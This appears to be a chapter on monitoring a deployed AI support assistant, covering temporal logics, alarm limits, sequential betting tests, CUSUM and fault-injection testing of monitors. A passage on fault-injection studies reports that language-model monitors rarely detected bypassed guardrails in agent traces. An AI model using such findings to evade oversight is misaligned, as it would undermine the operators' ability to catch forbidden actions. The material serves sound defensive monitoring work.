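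Some expectations do not fit these formulas. Elkoussy and Perez leave timing out of their rules, and ContrAgent handles elapsed time only as an addition outside its formal model, so even the 30-second rule needs support that agent monitors may lack. Rules about the content of a conversation need a further step. *TemporalGuard*, described in *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), turns each message into true-or-false statements before checking their order. If a language model makes that conversion, its mistakes carry into the verdict, as a judge's do. According to *SoK*, "a drift alarm fires within k steps" fits this kind of logic, but a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window needs arithmetic that plain LTL does not have.

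## Writing requirements on values and distributions

Every conversation may have satisfied all four rules on refunds, replies and handovers on the day the support assistant's mean score fell from 0.82 to 0.78. Those rules constrain which events occur and when, whereas a score is a number attached to an event. For requirements on numbers, we can borrow from engineers who build machines with sensors. They use the word "signal" for a quantity that varies over time, such as the daily mean score, the reply time or the share of tool calls that fail.

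### Kinds of requirement on a signal

*Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Boufaied, Jukss et al., 2021) sorts such requirements into a taxonomy. The taxonomy is for systems that combine software with physical machinery, but its types also suit the support assistant, as the examples in the table show.

| Type | What it constrains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data assertion | The value of a signal, throughout or during stated intervals | The daily mean score is at least 0.75 |
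| Spike | A brief rise or fall, by its height, width or slope | Reply time never jumps by 20 seconds and recovers within five minutes |
| Oscillation | A repeated swing, by its size or period | The hourly mean does not swing between two levels |
| Functional relation | A quantity calculated from several signals | Scores received, divided by conversations sampled, is at least 0.98 |
| Order relation | One signal's behaviour before or after another's | If the queue exceeds 100, reply time falls below 30 seconds within ten minutes |

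An order relation is a precedence or response pattern whose events are changes in signals, so its wording must distinguish events from states. "The mean is below 0.75" describes a state that can last for weeks, while "the mean becomes lower than 0.75" describes the event that starts it. If an engineer must respond to a low score, a monitor that checks for the state instead of the event will require a new response every day while the score stays low.

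To try out the taxonomy, Boufaied and colleagues classified 41 requirements, written in English, for the system that controls a satellite's orientation. They found 17 functional relations, 15 order relations, seven data assertions, one spike and one oscillation. The relations contained another 49 data assertions as parts. For example, "the modulus of the angular velocity is at most 1.5° per second" contains an assertion about a calculated quantity. The team also tallied the example properties in earlier papers. All 64 entries in the tally include data assertions, 48 include relations between signals, and ten include spikes.

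All 41 requirements fitted the taxonomy, although two needed rewording first. Two of the researchers classified them, and an expert from the satellite company checked the results. This is modest evidence that the taxonomy is complete, since the requirements came from one aerospace project and the taxonomy drew on the team's aerospace experience. None of the 41 concerns a failure rate or the distribution of many outputs, which are what teams monitoring AI systems watch most. Requirements of those kinds need the additional methods described later in this section.

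### How far a signal is from failing

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the operators "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) to comparisons between a signal and a constant, over stated time intervals. If s is the daily mean score, G[0,4](s ≥ 0.75) requires s to be at least 0.75 on each day from day 0 to day 4.

Because the comparisons involve numbers, a monitor can report how far the signal is from the point where the verdict would change, as well as whether it passes. This distance is called the robustness value. A monitor calculates it from the inside of the formula outwards:

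- For s ≥ c, the robustness is s − c. For s ≤ c, it is c − s.
- For "not p", it is the robustness of p with the sign reversed.
- For "p and q", it is the smaller of the two values, and for "p or q" the larger.
- For G over an interval, it is the smallest value in the interval, and for F the largest.

A positive result means that the property holds, and a negative result means that it fails. Here are five daily readings.

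| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score s | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| s − 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The robustness of G[0,4](s ≥ 0.75) is the smallest number in the bottom row, 0.03. The property holds, and it would still hold if every reading were off by less than 0.03. Over the first three days alone, the robustness was 0.06. A true-or-false verdict would have been "true" both times and would not have shown that the margin had halved.

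F[3,4](s ≥ 0.80) requires the score to reach 0.80 on day 3 or day 4. The differences on those days are −0.01 and −0.02. The larger is −0.01, so the property fails narrowly. Each daily mean has a standard error of about 0.009, so a failure by 0.01 could easily be chance, whereas the margin of 0.03 is more than three standard errors.

Robustness has the units of the signal, so margins for signals with different units cannot be compared directly. If a rule requires a score of at least 0.75 and a reply time of at most 30 seconds, the monitor might have to take the smaller of 0.03 points and 4 seconds, which is meaningless. The team first has to put the margins on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its usual daily variation. An equality such as s = 1 requires both s ≥ 1 and s ≤ 1, so its robustness is zero when s is exactly 1 and negative otherwise.

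STL also treats each reading as exact. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) points to a probabilistic version that Tiger developed for autonomous systems, in which a requirement can refer to the probability of a condition. For the support assistant, a requirement might be that the true mean is above 0.75 with at least 95% probability. This allows for random error in the readings if the model of the error is right, but it does not protect against a judge that has become more lenient.

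### Comparing a signal with its own past

STL cannot express "the mean never falls by more than 0.05 from one day to the next" because it can compare a signal only with constants, and this rule compares the signal with its own earlier value. For the same reason, STL cannot define a spike by its height, which is the difference between a peak and the low points beside it, or require that a signal rise without ever dipping.

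Two richer logics remove the limit but have drawbacks. STL* adds an operator that stores a signal's value at one moment for later comparison. It can express the height of a spike, but Boufaied and colleagues found that their formulas needed the widths of the spike's two halves in advance, which an engineer would rarely have. Signal first-order logic can refer to any moments and values, such as "there is a time t, and a later time u, such that s(u) is less than s(t) − 0.05". It covers every type in the taxonomy.

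The time needed to check an STL formula grows in proportion to the number of its parts and the length of the signal. For STL*, it grows exponentially with the number of nested stored values, and the known bound for signal first-order logic is far worse. When the team wrote, signal first-order logic had no tools, while STL had several, including rtamt, a library that generates monitors to report robustness for a running system.

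A simpler way around the limit is to calculate the required quantity before the data reaches the monitor. If the pipeline records d, today's mean minus yesterday's, then G(d ≥ −0.05) is an ordinary data assertion. But the calculation is now part of the measuring chain, so it can introduce errors. If yesterday's mean is missing and the program substitutes zero, d equals today's mean, about 0.8, and the check passes.

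Another way is to use a language with ready-made phrases for common shapes. SB-TemPsy-DSL, which grew out of the taxonomy, has phrases such as "exists spike in" and "rises monotonically reaching". *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties*, by Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues, uses it for a satellite requirement that one angle show at least one spike less than 90° high and less than half a second wide. The paper's sample trace has two spikes, both more than 150° high, that are 1.8 and 4.2 seconds wide, so it violates the requirement.

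An ordinary checker would report only "false", and the engineer would have to search the trace, which averaged 438,224 records in the researchers' industrial data. Their tool looks for 34 known ways of violating a property and reports the one it finds, for example that the signal has no spike at all. On the industrial data, it finished within a minute for about 84% of the combinations of trace and property, and it almost always produced a diagnosis when it finished. The researchers use "root cause" to mean a pattern in the recorded values, such as a spike that is too wide. That pattern doesn't tell the engineer whether the satellite moved or the sensor misread.

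### Rules about the data inside events

The temporal rules in the previous section treated a refund as an event that either occurs or doesn't. A refund record also contains an amount and an order number, and the company will want a rule that no refund exceeds what the customer paid for that order. To check this rule, the monitor has to look up the payment by order number and compare the two amounts.

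Gianola, Montali and Winkler (2026) study rules of this kind in *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)*. In their example, an agent shops for a concert ticket on a marketplace that offers one ticket at a time. It must always keep the cheapest suitable ticket bookmarked. The rule uses an operator that refers to the previous value of a variable. If the current offer is for the right concert and costs less than the previously bookmarked ticket, the bookmark must change to the current offer. If the offer is for another concert or costs more, the bookmark must stay the same.

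Like the monitors in the previous section, this monitor gives a final verdict once no continuation of the trace could change it. Until then, it reports whether the rule is currently satisfied or violated. Suppose the principal, the person the agent works for, also requires the agent to end up with ticket 123, which costs 100 euros. Once the agent has bookmarked a suitable ticket for 95 euros, it can never correctly go back to ticket 123. The monitor can therefore report a permanent violation at once, whereas a monitor that looked only at the past would have to wait until the end.

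This example also shows how easily such a rule can leave a gap. The printed formula covers cheaper and more expensive offers but not offers at the same price, so on a tie the agent may bookmark anything, including ticket 123. The early verdict would then be wrong. The intended behaviour, given in a footnote, is to keep the old ticket. Replacing "costs more" with "costs at least as much" would add this to the formula.

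Earlier research showed that no program can compute these verdicts for every property once the rules include arithmetic, but Gianola and colleagues identify classes of rules for which it is possible. One class allows a rule to compare values and look them up in a database, as long as the database's references aren't circular. Another limits how many earlier steps a rule can depend on. The ticket rule belongs to the first class, and so would "no refund exceeds the payment".

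The rule "All refunds on an order together don't exceed the payment" requires addition, which the comparison class doesn't allow. The payment tool could record the running total with each refund, so that the rule again compares two numbers. The researchers have built a prototype, MONTHE, but report only preliminary experiments with it. The method assumes that facts about past items never change, so it would not suit a company that edits the price of an order after the sale. Whichever tool the company uses, the monitor's copy of the payment database is part of the measuring chain. If the copy is a day old, a correct refund on this morning's order may look like a violation.

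### Rates over a moving window

Suppose the company wants at most 2% of the order-lookup tool's lookups to fail over any hour. LTL's operators combine true and false values, but they can't add up failures. If every hour contained exactly 417 lookups, an engineer could write a formula that forbids each possible combination of nine failures, but there are about 10¹⁸ combinations. A cleverer encoding would be shorter but would still work only for 417 lookups. In practice, the number of lookups varies, and the number of failures allowed varies with it, from eight among 417 lookups to 18 among 900.

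*SoK* lists two more natural solutions. One is a temporal logic with aggregation, which can count the records that meet a condition within a time window, much as a database query does. The other is a stream language, in which the engineer defines new streams of values calculated from the recorded ones.

Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *Striver*, explain the idea behind stream languages with two definitions. Let p be true or false at each record:

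always_p = p and the previous always_p (starting from true)

count_p = the previous count_p (starting from 0), plus 1 if p is true

The first definition is a temporal-logic monitor for "p has been true throughout". The second has the same structure, with addition in place of "and", and produces a number. To count failures over the last hour, the monitor adds each new failure to the previous count and subtracts each failure that has become an hour old. A second count, of all lookups, gives the denominator, and the requirement is a data assertion on the ratio.

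The monitor must subtract each failure when it becomes an hour old, even if no record arrives at that moment. RTLola, another stream language, calculates its results at fixed intervals, so old failures drop out at the next interval. Striver can use a timer to calculate a value at any moment, but a new event on the timer's stream cancels the pending timer. If failures ten minutes apart each started the same timer, only the last would expire. The monitor must keep a queue of failure times or, to save memory, sixty one-minute counts that it replaces in turn.

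The requirement should also cover hours with few or no lookups. With no lookups, the failure rate is 0/0, and the monitor should report that it has no evidence. With 20 lookups, a single failure gives a rate of 5%, which exceeds the 2% limit. The company might apply that limit only to hours with at least 100 lookups and set a separate limit on the number of failures in quieter hours.

### Distances between distributions

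The distribution of scores can change even when the mean stays steady. If half the replies score 0.64 and the other half 1.0, the mean is still 0.82 and the standard deviation is 0.18, close to the usual 0.20, but customers now fall into two groups with quite different experiences. To detect this, a monitor can compute a distance, a single number that measures how much the distribution of recent values differs from a reference distribution.

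For categories, a simple choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the categories' shares. The price rise changed the mix of routine conversations and billing disputes from 80/20 to 60/40. The distance is ½(|0.60 − 0.80| + |0.40 − 0.20|) = 0.20, so a fifth of the conversations would have to change category to restore the old mix. For scores, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two distributions in the share of scores at or below the same value.

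The monitor's daily distances form a signal like any other. The requirement "The topic mix stays within 0.1 of the reference" is the data assertion G(distance ≤ 0.1), and its robustness after the price rise is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1.

A limit of zero would be useless, because two samples from the same source almost never match exactly. With 500 conversations and an unchanged mix of 80% and 20%, the measured distance is typically one or two percentage points. It tends to be larger with more categories or a smaller sample. The company also has to choose a reference period, which defines what counts as normal. If the reference is the previous week, a slow decline may never produce a large distance, because the reference declines too. If it is last November, every seasonal change will count as a departure.

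A distance is also no better than a mean at identifying the cause. The mobile app's failing logger left the same mix in the log as the price rise did, so the distance is 0.20 in both cases.

### Checking records before using them

Many faults are easier to catch in single records than in totals. Engineers who build machine-learning pipelines therefore often validate data on arrival against a schema, a list of the fields that each record must have and the values that each may take. A schema for the judge's records could be:

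- conversation identifier: always present, and never the same in two records
- status: "ok" or "failed"
- score: a number from 0 to 1 if the status is "ok", and otherwise empty
- judge version: a name on the approved list
- event time: always present, and no later than the arrival time

Each line is a data assertion or a simple relation between fields. Other checks apply to a whole batch. For example, one might require the day's file to contain 500 records, and another might require that at most 1% of them have the status "failed".

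Where a check runs in the pipeline matters as much as what it checks. In the earlier example, where the query counted failed judge calls as zeros, validation before the query would find 24 failed records out of 500, or 4.8%, which exceeds the 1% limit. Validation after the query would have only the mean of 0.78 to check, and that is within the valid range of 0 to 1. Replacing missing scores with zeros before validation would also hide the failures if the status were lost too, because zero is a valid score.

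The 2026 framework by Jönsson and colleagues helps show where validation belongs in practice. It draws on interviews, surveys and workshops with companies, public agencies and research institutes, most of them Swedish, including Volvo Group and the Swedish Tax Agency. They separate general data preparation, which any model can use, from adaptation to a particular model, and argue that organisations should monitor data, model, inference and application together because deviations can start at any step. For the support assistant, this suggests one schema for the raw conversation log and another for the text sent to the judge. If the log passes and the text fails, the fault probably lies in the step between them.

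Interviews and workshops can show what organisations find useful, but not how many faults a schema catches or how often it rejects good records. The wider evidence is also limited, because few of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed had evaluated monitoring in production. The case for schemas rests mainly on how little effort they take and on reasoning about what a violation means.

### Impossible readings and unlikely readings

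Three of the 41 satellite requirements require a recorded vector to have a length of 1. Two of the vectors describe the satellite's orientation, and the third describes the direction of the sun. In these notations the length is always 1, wherever the satellite or the sun is. If the log contains a length of 1.3, the satellite's movement can't explain it, so a program must have calculated or recorded the vector wrongly.

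Another requirement is that the satellite's pointing error stay below 2° once 2,000 seconds have passed. A reading of 3° could equally come from a faulty sensor or from a satellite pointing the wrong way.

We can state the difference with the notation S(P, f, m), where P is the stream of inputs and right answers, f is the assistant and m is the measuring chain. A property is fault-only if a correctly working m satisfies it for every possible P and f. When a fault-only property fails, m must be faulty, even if a change in the customers or the assistant contributed to the failure. Any other property could also fail because of a real change in P or f. The table sorts eight properties of the support assistant, assuming the judge also reports its probabilities that a reply is good, fair or poor.

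| Property | A fault that could break it | A real change that could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Event times from one server never run backwards as its record numbers rise | Someone resets the server's clock | None |
| The judge's three probabilities add up to 1 | The logger drops one of them | None |
| Every score belongs to a reply in the log | The log loses the reply | None |
| The daily mean score is at least 0.80 | The judge becomes stricter | The replies get worse |
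| The topic mix stays within 0.1 of the reference | An app's logger drops records | A price rise brings more disputes |
| At most 2% of order lookups fail in any hour | The logger marks slow lookups as failures | The lookup service breaks |
| Twenty scores in a row are never identical | A cache returns old scores | The assistant sends everyone the same apology |
| A message arrives at least every ten minutes | The logger stops | A website failure keeps customers away |

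The last two properties are borderline. When one of them fails, a fault is often the likelier explanation, but real change can also break them, so they are not fault-only. How much likelier a fault is depends on details the property doesn't specify.

For frozen scores, one such detail is how finely the judge grades. If it gives exactly 0.90 to half of all replies and the 500 daily scores are independent, a run of twenty identical scores should begin by chance about once in eleven years, so a run is strong evidence that something has changed. If the judge gives 0.90 to 80% of replies, such a run begins about once a day and is not evidence of a change. Even a run that chance can't explain may come from the assistant, for example if the language model is down and every customer receives the same apology. A relation between signals separates these cases better, such as a requirement that if twenty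 replies in a row all differ, their scores should not all be the same. With this requirement, repetition by the assistant would not be mistaken for a cache fault, but the check still depends on how finely the judge grades.

The engineer still needs to know whether the logger kept sending heartbeats during the silent ten minutes. If it did, the engineer should check whether customers can reach the chat at all.

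A check labeled "fault-only" can fail even when the monitor has no fault. Three probabilities that the logger rounds to two decimals may add up to 0.99, so a check on their sum needs a small tolerance. Record identifiers may repeat because a sender is designed to retry when it gets no confirmation. Treating something rare as impossible is a more serious mistake. If the schema rejects any conversation longer than 200 messages as corrupt, it will discard the records of a customer who is stuck in a loop with the assistant, and the company will investigate the logger instead of the loop.

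A violation also doesn't show which program is faulty. In the satellite, the control software calculates one of the two orientation vectors, so an incorrect length may come from a defect in the monitored system. In the support assistant, the probabilities come from the judge, which belongs to m. If they were the assistant's own confidence figures, the same violation could come from a defect in f, and the property would not be fault-only as defined here.

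Passing every fault-only check proves much less than failing one. The updated judge from the first section scores replies 0.04 lower, but the event times still run forwards, the probabilities add up to 1, and every score is between 0 and 1 and belongs to a reply in the log. A correct judge could have produced exactly the same records on a day when the replies really were a little worse. By definition, a fault-only property holds on all records that a correct measuring chain could produce, so these records would pass any fault-only check, however many were added.

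The same argument applies to any fault that produces plausible values, such as the missing scores counted as zeros or the lost routine conversations. Checks on record counts or the status field can catch these faults, but only if the monitor records this data and the fault has left it intact. The changed judge affects neither the counts nor the status field, so these checks cannot catch it.

Two other satellite requirements seem to avoid this problem because they compare the measured and estimated rates of rotation with the real rate. The engineers could write them because their signals came from a simulator, which contains the true value. Neither a satellite in orbit nor the support assistant has such a signal. To detect a plausible fault, the team needs evidence from outside the day's records, such as the new judge's scores for old replies or a second measurement of the same quantity.

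## Setting alarm limits, testing the monitor and revising its requirements

Several requirements in the previous section contained an unjustified number, such as a daily mean score of at least 0.75. The support team can work out a limit from how much the quantity varies when nothing is wrong, how many false alarms the team will tolerate, and the smallest change it wants to catch.

### Choosing a limit

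On an ordinary day, the mean of 500 scores is about 0.82, with a standard error of 0.0089. If the team accepts one false alarm a year, the chance of a false alarm on any one day must be 1/365, or 0.27%. In a normal distribution, 0.27% of values lie more than 2.78 standard errors below the mean, so the alarm limit is 0.82 − 2.78 × 0.0089, or 0.795.

If the true mean falls to 0.78, this limit raises an alarm on the first day with 95% probability. If it falls only to 0.80, the probability is 29% a day, and the team waits three to four days on average for an alarm. To have a 90% chance of catching the smaller fall on the first day, the team would have to score about 1,650 conversations a day instead of 500. The limit of 0.75 would almost never raise an alarm if the true mean fell to 0.78.

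The standard error covers only the variation that comes from sampling 500 conversations. Daily means also vary with weekends, deliveries and holidays. If they have a standard deviation of 0.015 over two ordinary months, the limit of 0.795 produces a false alarm about every three weeks. It is therefore safer to calculate the limit from the spread of the daily means. Even then, two months of data are too few to show how extreme a once-a-year value would be, so the calculation relies on the far tail of the normal curve, where it may fit badly. Someone should also inspect the baseline period for faults, because any fault in it will count as normal.

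### The cost of looking often

A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, chance of raising at least one false alarm over 30 independent days. Testing more properties also raises the chance. With 40 independent properties at 1% each, the chance of at least one false alarm on any one day is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

Properties that read the same log tend to fail together, which lowers the 33%. Whether or not they do, dividing the allowed chance of a false alarm equally among the properties keeps the total within the limit. For a daily chance of at most 1% across all 40, each property gets 0.025%. This moves each property's alarm limit from 2.33 to 3.48 standard errors below the mean, so the monitor misses more small changes.

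Repeatedly testing one growing sample causes a similar problem. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, simulated a program that decides whether a system meets a requirement at least 90% of the time. The true rate was 89.9%, so any acceptance was a mistake. A test designed to be used once, but repeated as outcomes came in, accepted the system in 190 of 1,000 runs. At a true rate of 89%, it accepted the system in 56. Two tests designed for repeated use made no mistakes at either rate.

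But they needed more data. When the true rate was 98%, the misused single-look test accepted after a median of 54 outcomes. An exact test that spreads its error allowance over all the looks needed a median of 240, and a more general bound, which does not assume independent outcomes, needed 1,461.

### Betting that something is wrong

An anytime-valid test is a statistical test whose false-alarm guarantee holds no matter how often someone checks the result. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing is wrong.

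Suppose the team counts a scored conversation as a failure if the judge gives it less than 0.5, wants at most 5% to fail, and wants to catch a rise to 10%. The gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on every conversation. A failure multiplies the money by 0.10/0.05 = 2, and a pass multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 ≈ 0.947. Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the outcome at a 10% failure rate divided by its probability at 5%. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) gives this ratio as the simplest choice of bet.

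If exactly 5% of conversations fail, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1, so the game is fair. The gambler loses money on average if fewer fail and gains only if more do, so the monitor raises an alarm when the gambler's money reaches 20.

The limit of 20 comes from Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939. Let W_t be the money after t bets, starting from 1 and never negative. If its expected value after the next bet never exceeds its present value, then

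P(W_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

With α = 0.05, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates this with betting. The chance of doubling one's money in a single fair bet is at most one half, and Ville's inequality gives the same limit for ever doubling it in a series of them. The team can therefore check the value after every conversation and stop at any time. The outcomes don't have to be independent, but the chance of failure must stay at or below 5% at every step, given everything that came before. A tool that fails 3% of the time overall but 30% of the time during a nightly backup breaks that condition.

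To estimate the time to detection, take logarithms, so that multiplying becomes adding. At a failure rate of 10%, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

g = 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln 0.947 ≈ 0.0207 per conversation.

It has to reach ln 20, which is 3.00, and 3.00/0.0207 is about 145 conversations, or seven hours at 500 a day. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, log(1/α)/g, for such monitors. The result is a rough average. Five failures in a row are enough for an alarm, while an unlucky run can take several hundred conversations. Dividing the allowance among 40 properties raises the limit from 20 to 800 and the average from 145 conversations to about 324.

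With these multipliers, the gambler breaks even in the long run at a failure rate of 7.2%. If the rate rises from 5% to only 7%, the gambler loses money over time, and the alarm may never sound. The usual remedy is to split the starting unit among several gamblers who bet on different failure rates, such as 7%, 10% and 20%, and to track their combined money. A combination of fair games is also fair, so the guarantee still holds. Kurečka and colleagues combine 300 bets in this way.

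A long healthy period also delays detection. At a 5% failure rate, the logarithm of the gambler's money falls by about 0.017 per conversation, so almost nothing is left after 1,000 healthy conversations. Detecting a jump to 10% then takes about 950 more conversations, instead of the 145 it would take from a fresh start.

### Fixed windows, CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

A fixed-window test involves no betting. The team collects 150 scored conversations, counts the failures once, and raises an alarm if there are 13 or more. At a 5% failure rate, the chance of a false alarm is 3.9%. If the rate rises to 10%, the test detects the change with 75% probability. But the team gets no result before the 150th conversation, and repeating the test brings back the earlier problem of accumulating false alarms, with about a 54% chance of at least one over 20 windows. Rolling z-tests, which repeat such a comparison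 on overlapping windows, have failed badly in measurements on judge scores, as a later section describes.

*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) argues that betting tests, which let a team look at the results at any time, often lose substantial power when the sample size has a known maximum. According to *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), a test that allows 5% false alarms may produce only 3.2%, for instance, so its limit is stricter than necessary. A team that commits to a final observation can sometimes use a lower limit and detect changes sooner. If it keeps monitoring after that point, it may lose its guarantee on false alarms, so this approach suits a two-week trial of a new prompt better than a monitor with no end date.

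CUSUM (cumulative sum), an older method from industrial quality control, deals with the long healthy period by adding up evidence of a change and resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. In the betting game, this means restoring the gambler's money to one unit whenever it falls below that.

The resets remove the lifetime guarantee. CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, and the team can control only the average wait. If the alarm comes when the money reaches N, that wait is at least N conversations. This follows from a comparison with a gambler who adds a fresh unit of money before every conversation. In a fair game, this gambler's expected money equals the total added, so reaching N takes at least N conversations on average. The CUSUM gambler never has more money than this one, so CUSUM takes at least as long to reach N. Setting N to 182,500 keeps false alarms at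 least a year apart on average, and a jump to a 10% failure rate then takes about 590 conversations to detect, a little over a day.

CUSUM works on daily means too. Each day the monitor adds 0.81 minus the day's mean to a running total, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and raises an alarm if it exceeds 0.02. Three days in a row at 0.80 raise an alarm, although each is above the single-day limit of 0.795. If the daily means vary only through sampling error, a standard approximation predicts that this rule will give a false alarm about every two years and detect a lasting fall to 0.80 in two to three days. The single-day limit gives twice as many false alarms and takes longer to detect the fall.

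Page-Hinkley is a similar method that adds up the differences between expected and observed values. Implementations often use the stream's own running average as the expected value. In *How to Sustainably Monitor ML-Enabled Systems?*, Omar, Bogner and colleagues (2024) compared seven drift detectors on five artificial datasets, each with abrupt-drift and gradual-drift versions, and six kinds of model. They judged Page-Hinkley and three others too inaccurate for practical use. But they ran every detector at its default settings, and Page-Hinkley depends heavily on a limit that suits the scale of the data. They also gave the detectors the correct answer immediately after each prediction, which the support team cannot do.

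| Method | What it controls | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | Chance of a false alarm at one look | A sample size chosen in advance, and independent outcomes |
| Betting | Chance of a false alarm over the whole run | A failure probability within the limit at every step |
| CUSUM | Average time between false alarms | A known normal level, a chosen size of change, and independent outcomes |
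| Page-Hinkley | Nothing until someone tunes it | A steady level before the change, and settings that suit the data |

All four also assume that the numbers are right. A judge that becomes stricter makes the gambler rich just as a worse assistant does.

### Acceptance tests for the monitor

If a monitor raises no alarms, the system may be healthy or the monitor may be broken. To find out which, the team has to run the monitor on records whose correct verdict is already known.

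The simplest test is to replay known-good traces through the monitor and check that it raises no more alarms than the team has allowed for. The traces should come from a different period than the records used to set the limits. The replay also needs to be long. Thirty days without an alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of 9.5% a day, because a monitor with that rate has a 5% chance of raising no alarms in 30 days.

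Next, the team should check that each property can fail, by writing at least one trace that violates it. Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, ran a similar test on monitors for nine properties. For each property they generated ten traces that satisfied it and ten that violated it, each about 60 events long, and the monitors classified all 180 correctly. Such a test would have exposed the fortiss error described earlier, in which a property about a tool's availability passed although the tool was down throughout. The test doesn't show that a property means what the manager intended, a limitation that Carwehl and colleagues acknowledge for their own requirements.

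The third kind of test damages the telemetry on purpose. The team writes down the correct result before each test.

| Injected fault | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Remove an identity check that came before a refund, leaving a gap in the record numbers | The refund rule is undecided |
| Stop the mobile app's logger for an hour | A heartbeat alarm, and no verdict on mobile replies for that hour |
| Give every conversation the same score | An alarm for repeated scores |
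| Replace today's scores with yesterday's | An alarm for a copied day |
| Set the identity service's clock forward by an hour | An alarm for events dated later than their arrival |
| Deliver a minute's records in a different order | The same verdicts as before |
| Subtract 0.04 from every score | An alarm on the mean, with no claim about its cause |

The two tests with frozen scores need different checks. A rule that flags twenty identical scores in a row catches a constant value but misses a cache that returns yesterday's varied scores. Detecting the cached scores requires comparing the two days.

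Theory can help the team predict the correct results. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) defines a class of "monotone-witness" properties, which a finite set of events can establish and no further event can undo. "This conversation contains two refunds" is an example. For this class, as for the absence rules discussed earlier, lost records cannot create a false violation. *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric for Security Monitoring of Critical Edge-IoT Infrastructure* (2026) proves this, provided that the records stay in order and the monitor removes duplicates correctly. So if dropping records at random triggers the one-refund rule, the monitor has a bug.

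Dropped records can still hide a violation, so each test should also check that the monitor reports any missing records when it reports a pass. If the transport carries no information about gaps, the result is what *A Resilient Runtime-Verification Fabric* calls a "silent false all-clear".

"No identity check took place" is not monotone-witness, because a late record can overturn it. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification* handles such claims by having a source commit that it has reported everything from a given interval. After that, a late record from the interval can appear only if the source misreported. A test should send a late record of an identity check both before and after the commitment, since the correct result differs. Tests that only shuffle records are also worthwhile, because *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) points out that a transport can change verdicts by reordering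 the evidence even when no component fails.

To compare one version of the monitor with the next, the team needs repeatable faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a suitable schedule for agents that call tools. It injects seven kinds of fault, including timeouts, partial responses and stale data, at each eligible tool step with a probability between 0 and 0.5. Fixed random seeds give every system being compared matched fault conditions. Because the probability applies to each step, longer tasks are more likely to have a fault. At 0.1 per step, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one. A separate test replaces correct outputs with plausible but wrong ones, which raise no ordinary error.

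### What fault-injection studies have measured

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten kinds of fault into five systems of cooperating agents. The faults included failed or slow tools, repeated calls, misdirected requests and bypassed guardrails (checks that should block forbidden requests). The team collected 250 traces with a fault and 25 without. They audited the traces to confirm that each fault had left the expected signal. The audit was necessary because the agents' own working time varied so much that a 15-second delay between agents changed the measured time by anything from −3 to +26 seconds.

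Five language models then read the traces and tried to name the fault. Guessing would be right about 9% of the time. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, was right on 24.8% of the faulty traces and recognised 22 of the 25 clean ones. Its first three guesses included the right answer for 24 of the 25 traces with failed tools, but for only one of the 25 with bypassed guardrails. A reader can't tell a forged "pass" from a real one without knowing that the guardrail should have triggered.

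The low scores don't show that these faults are hard for every kind of monitor. Zhang and colleagues did not test a detector with fixed rules, and a data assertion could easily catch some of the faults, such as three identical calls or a tool that takes 15 seconds longer than usual. The faults also affected the agents and tools but left the telemetry intact, so the study doesn't measure how well a monitor detects that its own logger has failed.

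Injected faults can also be too easy to find. *CatchBench* (2026) took 188 recorded runs of software-repair agents and put one fault into each by altering a stored link between two steps. A baseline built around the way the faults were made ranked the faulty step first in all 188 runs and flagged none of the clean versions. A high score on such runs may only show that the detector recognises marks left by the injection method. For the support team, records saved from a past outage are a better test than records from which a program has deleted every tenth line.

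Kurečka and colleagues tested betting monitors on simulated systems, in 925 combinations of system, change and model. In each of the 148 combinations with nothing to detect, the share of runs with a false alarm stayed below the permitted 5%. Where there was something to detect, their new monitor missed 5.0% of the runs in which an idealised monitor that knew the true probabilities raised an alarm, and two existing designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%. In a subset of simulations where an agent moves around a grid with an unexpected wind, adding the agent's position to the monitor's inputs nearly doubled the number of runs it caught, so the choice of what to record can matter as much as the choice of test.

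The team should measure detection delay from the start of the injected fault to the alarm, so that it includes any wait for late records. Averaging the delay over detected faults alone can mislead, because a monitor that detects half of all faults within an hour and misses the rest has an average delay of under an hour. The team should therefore report the share of missed faults next to the median delay.

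### Changing a requirement after real drift

Once the team has confirmed that a change is real and lasting, the old requirement will keep raising unnecessary alarms. After the price rise, billing disputes make up 40% of conversations and the mean score stays near 0.78, below the limit of 0.795. It would be better to set separate limits for delivery questions, which average 0.86, and disputes, which average 0.66, than to lower the single limit to 0.755. The lower limit would stop the alarms, but if the old mix returned, the mean score could then fall by 0.06 because of worse answers without raising one. With separate limits, a change in the mix alone doesn't raise an alarm, but a decline in either group still does. Each group has fewer scores a day, so small changes take longer to detect.

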